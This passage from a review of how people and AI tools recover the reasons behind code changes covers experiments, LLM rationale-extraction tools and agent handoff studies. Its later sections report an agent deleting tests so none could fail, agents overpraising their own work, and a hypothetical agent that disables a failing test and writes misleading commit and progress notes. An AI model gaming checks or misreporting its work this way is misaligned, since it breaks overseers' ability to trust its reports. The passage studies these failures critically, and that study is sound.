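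The difference between teams was much larger. Six of nine teams with the documentation (67%) decided correctly, compared with one of nine without it (11%). But each team result covered five decisions. If all five had to be correct and each had a 64% chance, a team without documentation would succeed about 11% of the time (0.64 to the power of 5), which matches the observed rate. These teams therefore seem to have gained little from discussing the decisions. The same calculation with 86% for the documented teams gives 47%, so they did somewhat better than their members' individual results would predict, though nine teams are too few to conclude much from that.

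The study's main weakness is its definition of "correct". Falessi and colleagues counted the most popular choice as the correct one, after judging that it was also the most useful in every case. A student who chose something unusual for a good reason would have been marked wrong. The documentation could also have made students agree more without improving their decisions, because students who start from the same scores tend to reach the same total, even if the scores are bad.

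The experiment therefore comes closest to measuring whether people make a good change. Nobody scored the students on whether they could state the original designers' reasons. The experiment also compared a full explanation with none, whereas most newcomers have something in between, such as a short commit message and a long issue thread.

All nine teams said the documentation was useful, including the three that still failed to decide correctly with it. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers say they usually find the rationale they are looking for.

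The documentation took an average of 17 minutes per decision to write and three minutes to update. That seems like little time for a decision about a hospital's authentication system but a lot for one about a two-second pause.

Falessi and colleagues knew of only one earlier laboratory experiment that measured performance this way, by Bratthall and colleagues in 2000. Its 17 participants, from industry and universities, worked on realistic changes to two complex systems for embedded devices (computers built into other equipment). They had to predict what each change would affect, with or without a document that explained the design, written in retrospect much as Parnas and Clements recommend.

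People with the document were significantly faster and more often correct on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Predicting what a change will affect helps in making a good change, but a participant could do it well without knowing why the designers had built the system that way. With 17 people and one clear result out of two, the experiment suggests that a written rationale can help, but doesn't show how often.

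Perhaps the document contained what people needed for one system but not for the other. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, with a total of 75 master's students, on which parts of a rationale people need. The value of a part, such as the assumptions or the related requirements, depended on the reader's task. If designers recorded only the parts that readers had needed at least half the time, the document would be about half as long.

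These experiments measured what readers needed, not whether they understood it. They suggest that a newcomer's success depends on the task as well as the repository. A record that is good enough for renaming the reminder function may be useless for speeding it up.

### Can people find the right piece of history?

Hipikat, a tool that Cubranic, Murphy and colleagues tested with newcomers to a project, suggests bug reports, emails and documents that seem relevant to a piece of code. A good suggestion saves the newcomer a search, but they still have to read the material and work out what the developers decided.

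Bradley and Murphy (2011), in *Supporting Software History Exploration*, compared two other tools in more detail. They built one, Rationalizer, which adds "When?", "Who?" and "Why?" columns to the code editor. For each line, these show the date of the last change, who made it, and the commit message or a related bug report. The other, a copy of an earlier tool called Deep Intellisense, lists all the changes and bug reports connected with a method (a named block of code) when the reader selects it.

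The 11 participants, students and members of a local Java user group, worked on an unfamiliar open-source framework for building graphical editors. Each person answered four questions with one tool and four different questions with the other, and had at most seven minutes per question. The researchers scored the answers, and the table shows the median scores for the five questions they used to compare the tools.

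| Question | Rationalizer | Deep Intellisense copy |
|---|---|---|
| What did this line call before, which bug led to the change, and who made it? | 0% | 87.5% |
| What did the fix for a certain bug change, and in which version? | 0% | 75% |
| Which bug led someone to add this check, and who fixed it in which version? | 100% | 100% |
| Which methods in this class did a certain person change last? | 100% | 60% |
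| The same question about another class | 80% | 60% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Only five or six people used each tool for each question, so adding or removing one person could change a median a lot.

Both tools used the same history, so the zeros don't mean that the information was missing. Rationalizer, like `git blame`, shows the latest change to a line, and the reader has to open earlier versions one at a time. Some participants didn't realize they could open them.

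The Deep Intellisense copy caused other mistakes. Most participants looked through a person's old changes to find out which methods that person had changed last, and some of these participants listed methods that no longer existed.

The third question is the most relevant to design intent. The check stops a method from using a value that may be missing, and at least half of the participants using each tool found the bug that prompted it. But they could get full marks by giving the bug's number, the version that fixed it and the name of the person who committed the fix, without explaining what had gone wrong or why a check was the right remedy.

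Bradley and Murphy could mark these answers more reliably than anyone can mark answers about reasons, because bug numbers, names and versions are in the repository. The questions also had answers that participants could find. Newcomers looking for a reason may not find one, because often nobody wrote it down.

Participants who failed or took very long had usually gone wrong at some step, or couldn't see what to do next. Bradley and Murphy note that even experienced users might be misled about the rationale by a bug report that looks relevant at first, then have to backtrack. Their participants had a time limit and a specific question, which probably made such errors easier to notice. Someone who is only trying to understand the code may never notice them.

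How the history is organized affects readers' accuracy, as does the tool they use. In a controlled study by Tao and Kim, reviewers answered more accurately when they saw a tangled change split into groups. This supports the complaints about tangled commits in Codoban and colleagues' survey. Splitting the change makes it easier to see which lines belong together, but readers still have to infer the reason for a group if nobody wrote it down.

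The experiment in *Toward Better Understanding and Documentation of Rationale for Code Changes* (Al Safwan, 2023) concerns an earlier stage, when the developer may or may not write the explanation. Many GitHub projects give developers a pull request template, a form whose headings may ask for components of the rationale. Developers often have nothing to enter under some of these headings. Al Safwan trained statistical models to predict from a pull request's characteristics whether its author would leave such a heading empty.

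The models had high accuracy and recall. When they predicted that a developer would leave a heading blank, they were usually right, and they caught most of the headings that were left blank. No reader took part, so the experiment measured none of the three outcomes. The models could save developers some time by helping a project drop questions that don't suit a particular change, but they weren't designed to detect vague or mistaken reasons under the headings that developers do fill in.

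### What range do the results allow?

None of these studies gives an overall rate at which newcomers recover design intent, and averaging their percentages wouldn't produce one. None directly measures whether newcomers state the author's reason correctly, which is what recovery means in the strict sense.

Median scores for locating facts in the history ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the question and the tool. When people had to reconsider a decision, 64% made the usual choice without knowing the original reasons, and 86% did when they knew them. So people can often decide sensibly without recovering the intent, and a newcomer's successful change is weak evidence that they understood why the old code was there.

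Inferring a reason from little more than the code can be harder. In the jEdit study, only one of the 13 developers found the explanation that led to a better design. But the researchers had picked the line of code for its bad design, so a typical line is probably easier to explain.

In the Java sample, a reader who found everything on record and guessed nothing would learn the Goal for 97% of the commits, the Need for 54%, and at least one alternative for 14%. Actual readers miss some of the recorded information and correctly guess some that was never recorded. They probably do well on goals and badly on rejected alternatives, but nobody has measured either.

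Researchers could run a better test by asking developers to write down their reasons on the day of each commit, since most designers admit that they forget them. The developers would include anything they tried and abandoned, and keep these notes out of the repository. Newcomers would later reconstruct the reasons from the repository, and the researchers would compare the two accounts one component at a time. The newcomers should also change the code, so that the researchers can count how many end up like Ben or Carla.

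Without such notes, researchers have to mark the answers against the repository. A newcomer who correctly guessed that Ruth had already tried resending would then get no credit.

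## How well do language models recover the reasons for a change?

Researchers who build tools for this task also check the tools' answers against the repository. The tools use language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Such a model can read a long issue thread in seconds, while the annotators of the 63 Java commits needed about an hour per commit. That would save newcomers a lot of searching if the model finds the reasons people wrote down and doesn't make up others when they wrote none.

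### How Argus works

Argus, the tool that *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* introduces, takes one commit and works in three steps.

First, Argus collects the commit message, the diff, the comments in the changed code, and any issue threads, pull requests and code reviews connected with the commit. It splits all the text into sentences. Nobody removes the threads that turn out to be about another change, so it has to deal with them, as a newcomer would.

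Second, a language model labels each sentence as Goal, Need, Alternatives or none of these. The researchers left out the other components because they had found very few examples of them. The model's instructions include definitions, the diff, and two example commits with the correct labels and an explanation of each one. The model labels every sentence three times, and Argus keeps the labels that come up at least twice.

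Third, the model uses the diff and the labeled sentences to write a short summary of each component. For the Retrofit commit that lets developers set a status code, Argus took the Need from the first comment in the pull request, so a newcomer can learn it from the summary without opening that discussion.

### How often it picks the right sentences

The researchers wrote and refined the instructions on 13 commits and kept the other 50 for the test. They measured precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds. Suppose four sentences in an issue thread give a reason, and the model marks six sentences as reasons, including three of those four. Its precision is three out of six, or 50%, and its recall is three out of four, or 75%.

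Argus gave 319 labels on the 50 test commits, and 164 were right, so its precision was 51.4%. It missed 12 labels it should have given, so its recall was 93.2% (164 out of 176).

| Component | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 105 | 32 | 5 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 51 | 79 | 5 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 8 | 44 | 2 | 15.4% | 80.0% |

Precision is low for Need and Alternatives partly because these sentences are rare. Of the 2,280 test sentences, 2,224 did not express a Need, and the model correctly classified 96% of those. It wrongly labeled the other 79 as Need, more than the 51 Need sentences it identified correctly.

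The researchers preferred that the model label too many sentences rather than too few, because a sentence it misses cannot appear in the summary. Explaining the labels helped more than giving examples. On the commits used for development, precision stayed at 62% when the researchers added two labeled examples and rose to 72% when they also explained the labels. Precision then fell to 51% on new commits, which suggests that the instructions were tailored slightly too closely to the development commits.

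Many of the mistakes are ones a hurried newcomer could make. In one Spring Boot issue, somebody complains that debug mode doesn't log certain messages. The model labeled this complaint as the Need for a commit that only tidied the code and removed an unnecessary package. In another Spring Boot thread, a developer introduces a proposal as "another option", and the model labeled it as an alternative, although the diff shows that the developers adopted it. In issue 666, the OkHttp thread about the ALPN crashes, the model labeled a suggested workaround as an alternative. Someone had replied that the workaround was already in place, so it couldn't have been the remedy.

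Only 12 of the 311 sentences that Argus marked came from irrelevant threads, so Argus mostly erred by misreading relevant ones.

### What the mistakes do to the summaries

Two researchers compared the summaries with ones the annotators had written, rating each from 1 to 5 for how much of the recorded reasoning it covered and for how little it added. Goal summaries averaged 4.5 for coverage and 3.7 for avoiding additions, Need summaries 3.5 and 3.2, and Alternatives summaries 2.1 and 1.5.

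These averages reflect labelling errors as well as the quality of the summaries. A single wrong label can lead Argus to summarize something that isn't there. The annotators found no Need for 25 of the 50 commits, but Argus wrote one for nine of them. It also described alternatives for nine of the 45 commits without any, and a Goal for both of the commits without one. The researchers gave each of these summaries the lowest rating on both scales.

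Without those cases, coverage would average about 4.4 for Need and about 4 for Alternatives. The model therefore summarizes reasons well when they exist, and its main weakness is failing to detect when there are none. The problem is worst for alternatives, which the developers in Al Safwan and colleagues' study rated among the hardest components to find. The researchers rated alternatives for 14 commits, and in nine of them the alternatives came only from Argus. A newcomer should assume that a list of rejected options from Argus is probably wrong until they have read the thread.

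### Other models, and what programmers thought

Argus uses o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that was among the stronger ones in mid-2025. When the researchers gave the same instructions to two newer models, recall hardly changed, but precision fell to 42.3% with GPT-5.2 and 29.4% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers suggest that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that only provide background. However, they had developed the instructions for o4-mini. When they adapted them to GPT-5.2, its precision rose to 52.4% with a recall of 91.5%, about the same as o4-mini's results. The wording of the instructions therefore explains most of the gap for GPT-5.2, but not for Gemini, whose precision reached only 32.9% with its own instructions.

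The choice of model made little difference to the summaries once the sentences were selected. All three models had the same average ratings for Alternatives, as one would expect if the errors come from the labels. These models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may label sentences more accurately.

Twelve Java programmers then rated Argus's summaries of 18 commits, which they saw alongside each commit's message and diff. They agreed in 29 of 35 ratings that the summaries helped them understand the reasons for the change, and in 30 that the summaries could save effort. One wrote that they could tell from the commit message only that the change was meant to restore something, but learned from the summary why it was necessary.

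The programmers may have found incorrect summaries useful, because they didn't see the issue threads or pull requests and couldn't check a reason that sounded right. One noticed that a summary didn't match the commit, but the diff could only reveal errors of that kind, so a false reason for an accurately described change would probably have gone unnoticed. The study also had no group without summaries and didn't test whether participants understood the changes any better. In Falessi and colleagues' experiment, even the teams that made the wrong decision had called the documentation useful.

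### Connecting arguments and finding conflicts

Argus labels sentences but doesn't connect an objection to the proposal it concerns. DRMiner, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2024 for issue threads, tries to make that connection. It first picks out the sentences about design. To do this, it has BERT, an older and smaller language model, fill in a blank with a word such as "closely" or "hardly" that shows how strongly a sentence relates to the issue's title. It also considers clues such as the sentence's position in the thread, words like "however", and whether the person who opened the issue wrote the sentence.

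DRMiner then compares the sentences in pairs to decide whether one argues for or against a solution in the other, whether both describe the same thing, or whether they are unrelated. Finally, it uses fixed rules to group each solution with its arguments. In Ruth's thread, this should connect her remark about the extra cost to Daniel's suggestion of the bulk service.

The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65%, 7% better than GPT-4's. That is reasonable for tangled discussions, but a newcomer would still have to check the connections and find out which solution the team adopted.

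A newcomer may also want to know whether a planned change conflicts with an earlier decision. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025), in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, looked for such conflicts in their Linux kernel dataset. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to copy out the decision and the reason from 774 sentences that contained both. It returned both for 527. Other models then compared every pair of decisions, about 139,000 in total, and flagged 29 pairs as similar and 396 as contradictory.

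The researchers checked only samples of these pairs, and several of their examples aren't conflicts. In one, a commit adds a function and another replaces it, which is normal in software development. In another, the researchers note, the decisions only seem to conflict because they concern different settings with similar names.

They also looked for pairs where the decisions contradicted each other but the reasons were similar, or the reverse, and found 86. They print three of these and conclude that the tool should not have linked the decisions in any of the three. The 396 contradictions are therefore best treated as pairs that a developer might want to look at. Even a false alarm can be useful, because a newcomer who learns that a later commit replaced a function knows not to rely on the reasons for the original one.

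### Separating purposes without naming them

In a tangled commit, the reader first has to work out which lines belong together. Lin and colleagues tested this step in AtomicCommitBench by having AI agents divide squashed diffs back into commits. The agents sort hunks, or continuous blocks of added and deleted lines, and half of the 800 diffs had 12 hunks or more. An agent can read the project as it was before the change. It has to decide how many commits to make, assign every hunk to one of them, order the commits, and write a short message for each.

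Sorting the hunks by file isn't enough to recover the original commits, because in 35% of the diffs at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and 60% of the original commits changed more than one file.

One check is whether the proposed commits can be applied in order without conflicts. Nearly every method passes this, including putting the whole diff into a single commit. The main score is based on whether the agent and the developer agree, for each pair of hunks, on putting them in the same commit or in separate ones. If Ruth's diff had contained the pause, a test for it and the new subject line, an agent should have put the pause and its test in one commit and the subject line in another.

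GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored highest, at 0.46. The other three models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, where GLM-5 scored 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 0.31 and Kimi K2.5 0.29. The last two did worse than the simple rule of one commit per file, which scored 0.34. On the hardest fifth of the diffs, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.41, while Kimi fell to 0.12. Some of GPT-5.4's lead could come from Codex rather than the model.

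The agents tended to combine unrelated changes because the changes were in the same file. They also attached tests and helper code to the nearest edit when the tests and code belonged with a change elsewhere. Researchers often test such methods on artificial mixtures of unrelated commits, but these are too easy. A simple grouping program scored 0.33 higher on them than on real diffs, where one developer's consecutive changes often affect the same files.

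Lin and colleagues also compared the agents with each other. Kimi's groupings agreed much more with GLM-5's (0.50) than with the developers' (0.29), and MiniMax's showed the same pattern. Similar answers from two models are therefore not proof that a newcomer has found what the developer had in mind.

The benchmark tests whether a model can separate purposes, but not whether it can name the reasons for them. The researchers collected the agents' commit messages but did not score them. An agent could separate the pause from the subject line perfectly without knowing that the mail provider has a limit.

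### Reasons that nobody recorded

The main objection to using language models for this work is that they can write a plausible reason whether or not anyone recorded one. Suppose a newcomer shows a model only Ruth's line, with its comment "not too fast", and asks what the pause is for. The model might answer that the pause keeps the program under the mail provider's limit. This would be correct, but only a guess based on what such pauses are usually for. The same answer, worded just as confidently, could be wrong for another program. Either way, the newcomer would not learn that resending locks the account.

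Some tools can't avoid such guesses. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* discusses a model that Casillo and colleagues trained to write the reason for a change from the code changes alone. They trained it on commits whose messages contained a reason, so it had no examples of changes without one. The same diff can also fit several reasons that call for different actions, as the ALPN deletion showed.

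Argus is less prone to this problem because it starts from sentences that people wrote. For nine commits without a Need, it produced one by mislabeling real sentences. Some of the nine may be defensible, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counts as a Need. But a real sentence about the wrong problem can be more convincing than an invented one, because it comes from the right discussion and uses the right technical terms.

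A good tool would also report when it finds no reason. Argus left the Need blank for 16 of the 25 commits where the annotators had found none. How readily a model gives such an answer can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Dhaouadi and colleagues tested theirs on 25 sentences, each containing a decision and a reason, and told the model to answer "None" if it couldn't find one or the other. It answered "None" at least once for 23 of the 25. When they added to the instructions that all the sentences express both a decision and the reason for it, the number fell to two.

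That statement was true of their sentences, but a newcomer can't say the same about a repository where many commits have no recorded reason. It also encourages the model to return something as a reason. When one kernel developer wrote that part of a change could be done without a certain lock "AFAICS" ("as far as I can see"), the model returned the abbreviation as the reason. The trial shows how easily wording can suppress the answer "None", but it doesn't show how many false reasons result, because the researchers didn't test sentences without a reason. Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording.

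Three of the 12 programmers who rated Argus asked for its summaries to show where the information came from. Argus already records the source sentences for each summary, so this would be easy to add. A newcomer could then go from the supposed alternative in the ALPN summary to the suggestion in issue 666, read the reply, and see that the workaround was already in place.

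## How does a fresh AI agent differ from a human newcomer?

Argus addresses a person who will then do the work. AI agents now often do this work too, on code that another instance wrote a few hours earlier.

### What happens between two sessions

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The task, the files an agent has opened and the output of its commands all take up room in it. When the session ends, this text is lost unless another program has saved it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simple example, a research prototype named Ark. During a task, Ark keeps a list of every tool it has run and the results, but it never writes the list to disk, so the next run starts with an empty one.

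Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares a long-running agent project to one whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. To address this, Anthropic has the first session write a setup script, a progress file that logs what agents have done, and a list of the features the finished program needs, then make a first commit. Each later session reads the progress file and the git history to see where the project stands, makes some progress, and leaves an update.

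Anthropic adopted this after watching agents fail at requests such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving it undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, a new instance would see that much was already working and declare the job done. It may have understood every file it opened, but it misunderstood the aim of the whole project.

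Larger projects use the same approach. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents began every session without context and spent considerable time orienting themselves, so Carlini told them to maintain extensive progress files. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can set up a basic version of such a system in an evening.

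Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had an agent write a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. He warns that sessions will retry the same failed approaches if the progress file doesn't list them. His sample entry records a numerical method the agent tried, why it failed and what replaced it. Ruth never wrote an explanation like this about resending. An earlier version of his post, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), calls the failed approaches the most important part of the file. It also recommends telling each session to read the current status before writing any code.

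These accounts come mostly from Anthropic's own staff, and they describe failures without counting them. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how well successors took over after an agent was interrupted at 181 points across 75 real programming tasks, leaving a half-changed repository. With only the repository and the original task, a successor running the same model, Qwen, needed a median of 99 steps (actions and tool outputs), compared with 41 when it also had the full log of the earlier run. Much of the extra work went into finding out why files had changed and repeating tests the first agent had already run. In the 110 cases where the task was still unfinished, successors with only the repository completed between 14% and 24%, depending on the model. The best kind of record for each model raised this to between 24% and 28%, so records reduced the work more reliably than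 they helped successors finish the task.

### Nobody to ask

Human newcomers usually ask a colleague when they can't tell from the code why it was written a certain way. A fresh agent can't ask the earlier instance, because that instance's context is gone. It may be able to ask the user, who knows what the task was but not necessarily why the earlier instance chose a particular method.

How much a fresh agent can learn about earlier work depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps, outside the context window, a log of everything that happened in a session. A new run can fetch the log and reread the events that led up to a particular action. Git-ai, a tool that Stetsenko (2026) discusses in *Lore*, links each line an agent wrote to the conversation that produced it.

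The log is better in one respect than what Ruth's successor had. If an agent had tried resending the refused messages, the log would contain both the command and the provider's error, even if the agent never mentioned them.

But many teams don't keep these logs. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) argues that most of the reasoning behind agents' changes disappears with the session transcripts. The paper promotes a tool that saves them, so Guo has an interest in the problem, but the description matches the other accounts. Guo also found that a decision often develops over several sessions, so no single transcript explains it. The test used only 15 questions per project, so this is more a plausible observation than a measured rate.

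Even a complete log won't cover questions that never came up, such as whether a second program can safely send mail through the same account. A colleague could answer that for a human newcomer, but a fresh agent would have to infer the answer from the log.

### No months on the project

People stop being newcomers as they learn a project, and some become the team historian. In Carlini's project, the last agent session began with no more memory of the work than the first, though it had more files to read. If Naur was right that programmers carry the understanding of a program in their heads, each session has to rebuild that understanding and loses it when the session ends.

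Written notes replace some of this experience, but any error in them reaches every reader. A developer who discovers that a document is wrong will remember it next time, but a fresh agent won't, so somebody has to correct the file. Course slides from UT Austin recommend deleting obsolete notes for this reason, though they include no data.

It is well documented that AI agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but the claim that this makes their work worse rests mostly on argument. Carlini reports that agents building a compiler often rewrote functions that already existed, and that late in the project new features frequently broke old ones. Workers who don't know the code would make these mistakes, but Carlini thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, which could also explain them. He had no long-serving agent to compare with.

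Sessions are also getting longer. In a later post on designing harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools), Anthropic explains that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as its context filled, so developers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent. With Opus 4.5, the developer could drop the resets, and one agent worked for hours while the harness summarized the older parts of its context. These sessions still don't last months, and a summary can omit a reason, just as a commit message can.

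### Fast reading, limited room

An agent reads so fast that it has less reason than a person to stop at the first comment in an issue thread, but it can have difficulty using what it has read. According to slhck.info (2026), context windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but a model can get worse at using information long before the window is full, especially when the relevant detail is buried in other text, as Ruth's reply about the July contract is.

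Some tools therefore limit what an agent reads at the start. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) proposes that a new agent start with short files on the handoff, the current state, past decisions and open tasks, and look up parts of the full log only when it needs them.

KC and Budathoki's results suggest that a fairly long record does no harm. With the full log, the successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with notes, yet all three models they tested needed the fewest steps with the log. However, each log covered a single interrupted task, and the logs of 2,000 sessions would not fit in a prompt. Context limits probably matter for a large project, but it isn't clear how long a history can get before a successor starts to miss the reasons recorded in it.

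### The same model twice

A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are the same in every run. If the earlier instance and the fresh agent use the same model, the fresh agent's guess at the reason for a design choice may therefore be close to the real one. The nearest human case is reading your own old code, which few of the developers LaToza and colleagues surveyed found a serious problem. But those developers probably also remembered something about writing it.

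Shared weights could equally make errors harder to catch, because whatever made a bad shortcut look reasonable to the first instance may also make it look reasonable to the second.

KC and Budathoki's data allow a rough check on whether an agent finds its own model's work easier to pick up, although they didn't design the study to test this. With only the repository to go by, a successor running the model Devstral took a median of 173 steps when it continued Devstral's work, 175 after Qwen and 179 after Gemma, which is hardly any sign of a benefit. The comparison is uneven because Devstral's runs more often reached the point just after a failed test, where takeovers added the most work. The number of steps also doesn't show whether the successor correctly identified the reasons behind the earlier work.

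*That time it tried to delete all my tests* (Jesse, 2026) describes what looks like stronger evidence. Over three days, Claude removed one check from a test, then a whole test file, and then nearly ran a command to delete every test in the project. Jesse opened five new sessions and asked each one why it had done this. Four gave almost the same answer, which was that the project's instructions made the agent responsible for all tests and treated a single failing test as close to a failed project, and deleting the tests meant none could fail.

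The sessions answered as if explaining their own behavior, but none of them had deleted anything, so they were guessing about earlier instances. All five may have agreed because they share weights, but they also had the same instructions. Jesse then added a line that a reduction in test coverage is worse than a failing test, and the deletions stopped. This fits the explanation, but a clear instruction to protect tests might have worked whatever the cause. Jesse was also paraphrasing from memory because the logs were gone.

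The evidence that models share blind spots is somewhat better. Anthropic's post on harness design reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. Giving the review to a separate agent helped, but that agent also tended to judge text and code from language models generously. It would find a real problem, then talk itself into approving the work anyway. The developer had to revise the reviewer's instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable. These are one developer's observations, and they don't compare reviewers that have the same weights as the agent that did the work with reviewers that have different ones.

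### A record that an agent wrote

Stetsenko claims that agents' commit messages typically summarize the diff and leave out constraints and rejected options. He proposes a format for recording them but hasn't tested it. If he is right, agents share this habit with humans, since the messages in the five Java projects also stated the Goal far more often than the Need.

The more worrying difference is that a language model can describe a bad change in a complete, calm sentence as easily as a good one. The reader then loses a warning that human records often contain, such as a hurried developer's "fix stuff" message or a comment admitting that the code is a hack.

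This is still an argument. The self-praise Anthropic observed supports it, but came from agents asked to evaluate their work, not from commit messages. Agents can also leave good records. Mishra-Sharma learned a surprising amount of physics from his agent's commit log, which he says "reads like lab notes from a fast, hyper-literal postdoc." For a while, though, the same agent was testing its code at only one set of values. A log entry from that period saying that all tests had passed would have misled readers, even if it was true and well written.

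KC and Budathoki told their successors to treat the handoff record as evidence and check it against the repository. They still list trusting the predecessor's interpretation too much as one way a record can do harm.

### Three aims that can come apart

When an agent continues another agent's work, the question "what was this code for?" can have three different answers. The assigned aim is what the user asked for. The pursued aim is what the earlier agent was working toward, as far as its actions show. The inferred aim is what the fresh agent concludes from the files it finds.

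The design intent of agent-written code is the aim the earlier instance actually pursued, which may differ from the aim it was assigned. A fresh agent needs the pursued aim to understand the code, but it usually needs the assigned aim to decide what to do next. If the earlier instance strayed from its assignment, a fresh agent that follows the pursued aim will continue in the wrong direction, even if it has reconstructed that aim perfectly.

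Anthropic's own method shows how a user's request and an agent's interpretation of it can drift apart without any misbehavior. The first session turned a one-line request for a clone of claude.ai into a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing, and later sessions worked through the list. This is a sensible way to keep agents from declaring the work finished too early, but it also means that later sessions work from another agent's interpretation. In the newer harness, a planning agent expanded one sentence about a retro game maker into 16 features, including music and a way to share games by link, which the sentence hadn't mentioned. These additions weren't errors, because the developer had told the planner to be ambitious. But a successor with only the feature list couldn't tell which items the user had asked for, and if the planner had misunderstood the request, every later session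 would have built the wrong thing.

Human teams have this problem whenever a manager rewrites a customer's request. A newcomer who finds a feature strange can at least ask whether the customer wanted it.

### A disabled test

Suppose the library asks an agent to make the nightly run of Ruth's program faster while ensuring that every reminder still arrives. By now somebody has added a test that imitates the provider's limit of 30 messages a minute.

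The first instance shortens the pause to one second. The program now sends about 60 messages a minute, and the test fails. The instance marks the test so that the computer skips it, and commits that too. Then its context ends. The log contains two new messages:

```
Shorten pause between reminder emails
Clean up obsolete reminder test
```

The progress file also reads, "Nightly run takes half as long. All tests pass." Both statements are accurate, because a skipped test doesn't count as a failure.

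The first instance was asked to make the program run faster while still reaching every reader. By the second commit, it was trying to make all the tests pass. A fresh agent that trusts the log will infer that the first instance sped up the program and tidied the tests. It may also conclude from the word "obsolete" that the provider has lifted its limit, and might then remove the pause altogether.

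The second commit's diff is the first hint that something is wrong, because it only disables the test, and someone cleaning up an obsolete test would normally delete it. The fresh agent can then run the test on the version from before both commits, where it passes, and on the current version, where it fails. The shorter pause therefore caused the failure.

The first instance may still have been right that the test was obsolete, since the library may have signed a new contract with a higher limit. Nothing in the repository can settle this. The fresh agent also can't tell whether the first instance believed its own description or needed an excuse, but either way it should restore the test and the two-second pause, and ask the library about the limit.

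A human newcomer could be misled by the same log, but might have been suspicious of a colleague who switches off tests, and would remember the incident when reading that colleague's other commits. The next fresh agent will know about the incident only if this one writes it down.

### Which human findings carry over?

Findings about the record itself should hold for any reader, including an AI agent, but most findings that depend on colleagues, moods or long experience should not apply to an agent. For several other findings, nobody has yet compared agents with human newcomers.

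| Finding about people | For a fresh agent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rarely write down the options they rejected | Should carry over | The information is missing for every reader, and Mishra-Sharma warns that sessions then repeat dead ends |
| One diff can fit several reasons | Should carry over | Reading the same diff faster adds no evidence |
| Outdated comments and tangled commits mislead readers | Should carry over | A false comment is false for an agent too, and the agents in AtomicCommitBench struggled to separate mixed changes |
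| Developers ask a colleague before they search the documents | Should not | The earlier instance can't answer, though the user sometimes can |
| Newcomers turn into the people whom others ask | Should not | Only the files accumulate |
| Some developers stop searching because they are frustrated or afraid to intrude | Should not | An agent stops for other reasons, such as a full context or a false belief that the job is done |
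| Readers skip long discussions | Untested | Reading costs an agent little, but it still has to decide to open the thread |
| Experts recognize a design that novices miss | Untested | A model's training covers more code than any expert has read, but the jEdit study included no agents |
| Readers who can't explain odd code may take it for an oversight and delete it | Untested | Shared weights could make the guess better or the mistake more likely |
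| People decide better when they know the reasons for an earlier decision | Untested | KC and Budathoki compared whole records, without isolating the reasons in them |
| People call documentation useful even when they go wrong with it | Untested | Agents sometimes trust a predecessor's account too much, but it isn't clear how often |

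## Does the history help a fresh agent or mislead it?

Reading the commit log could make a fresh agent's work worse if the log is wrong or distracts from the code. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*. They gave agents broken code that other agents had written, with or without a history of the changes, and counted how often the agents repaired it.

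### Repairing another agent's patch

The broken code came from published runs of SWE-CI, a benchmark in which agents extend existing Python projects over several rounds. The researchers collected 453 patches by six agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each patch contained a regression, meaning it broke tests that had previously passed. The patches were large, with a median of seven changed files, and mixed several purposes.

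The researchers then made up a history for each patch. Their tool, RucTangle, has a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) sort the changes into commits by purpose, put the commits in order and write a message for each. The tool applies the commits one at a time and checks after each that the project's tests can still load. If they can't, it reorders the commits, has the model regroup them or, as a last resort, merges neighboring ones. The final code stays as the first agent left it.

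Because the code runs after every commit, the tool can use git bisect, a command that searches for the commit where a test began to fail. It tests a version in the middle of the history, then the middle of the half that must contain the fault, and so on. With eight commits, this takes about three rounds. The repair agent received the history and the name of the suspect commit.

In the comparison condition, the agent had the same broken code, failure information and 80-step limit, but no history. A repair counted as successful only if it made all the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

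Two models attempted every patch three times in each condition. Four others made one attempt at each of 150 patches.

| Model | Successful repairs without history | With history | All failing tests fixed, without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
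| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The last two columns include repairs that fixed the failing tests but broke others.

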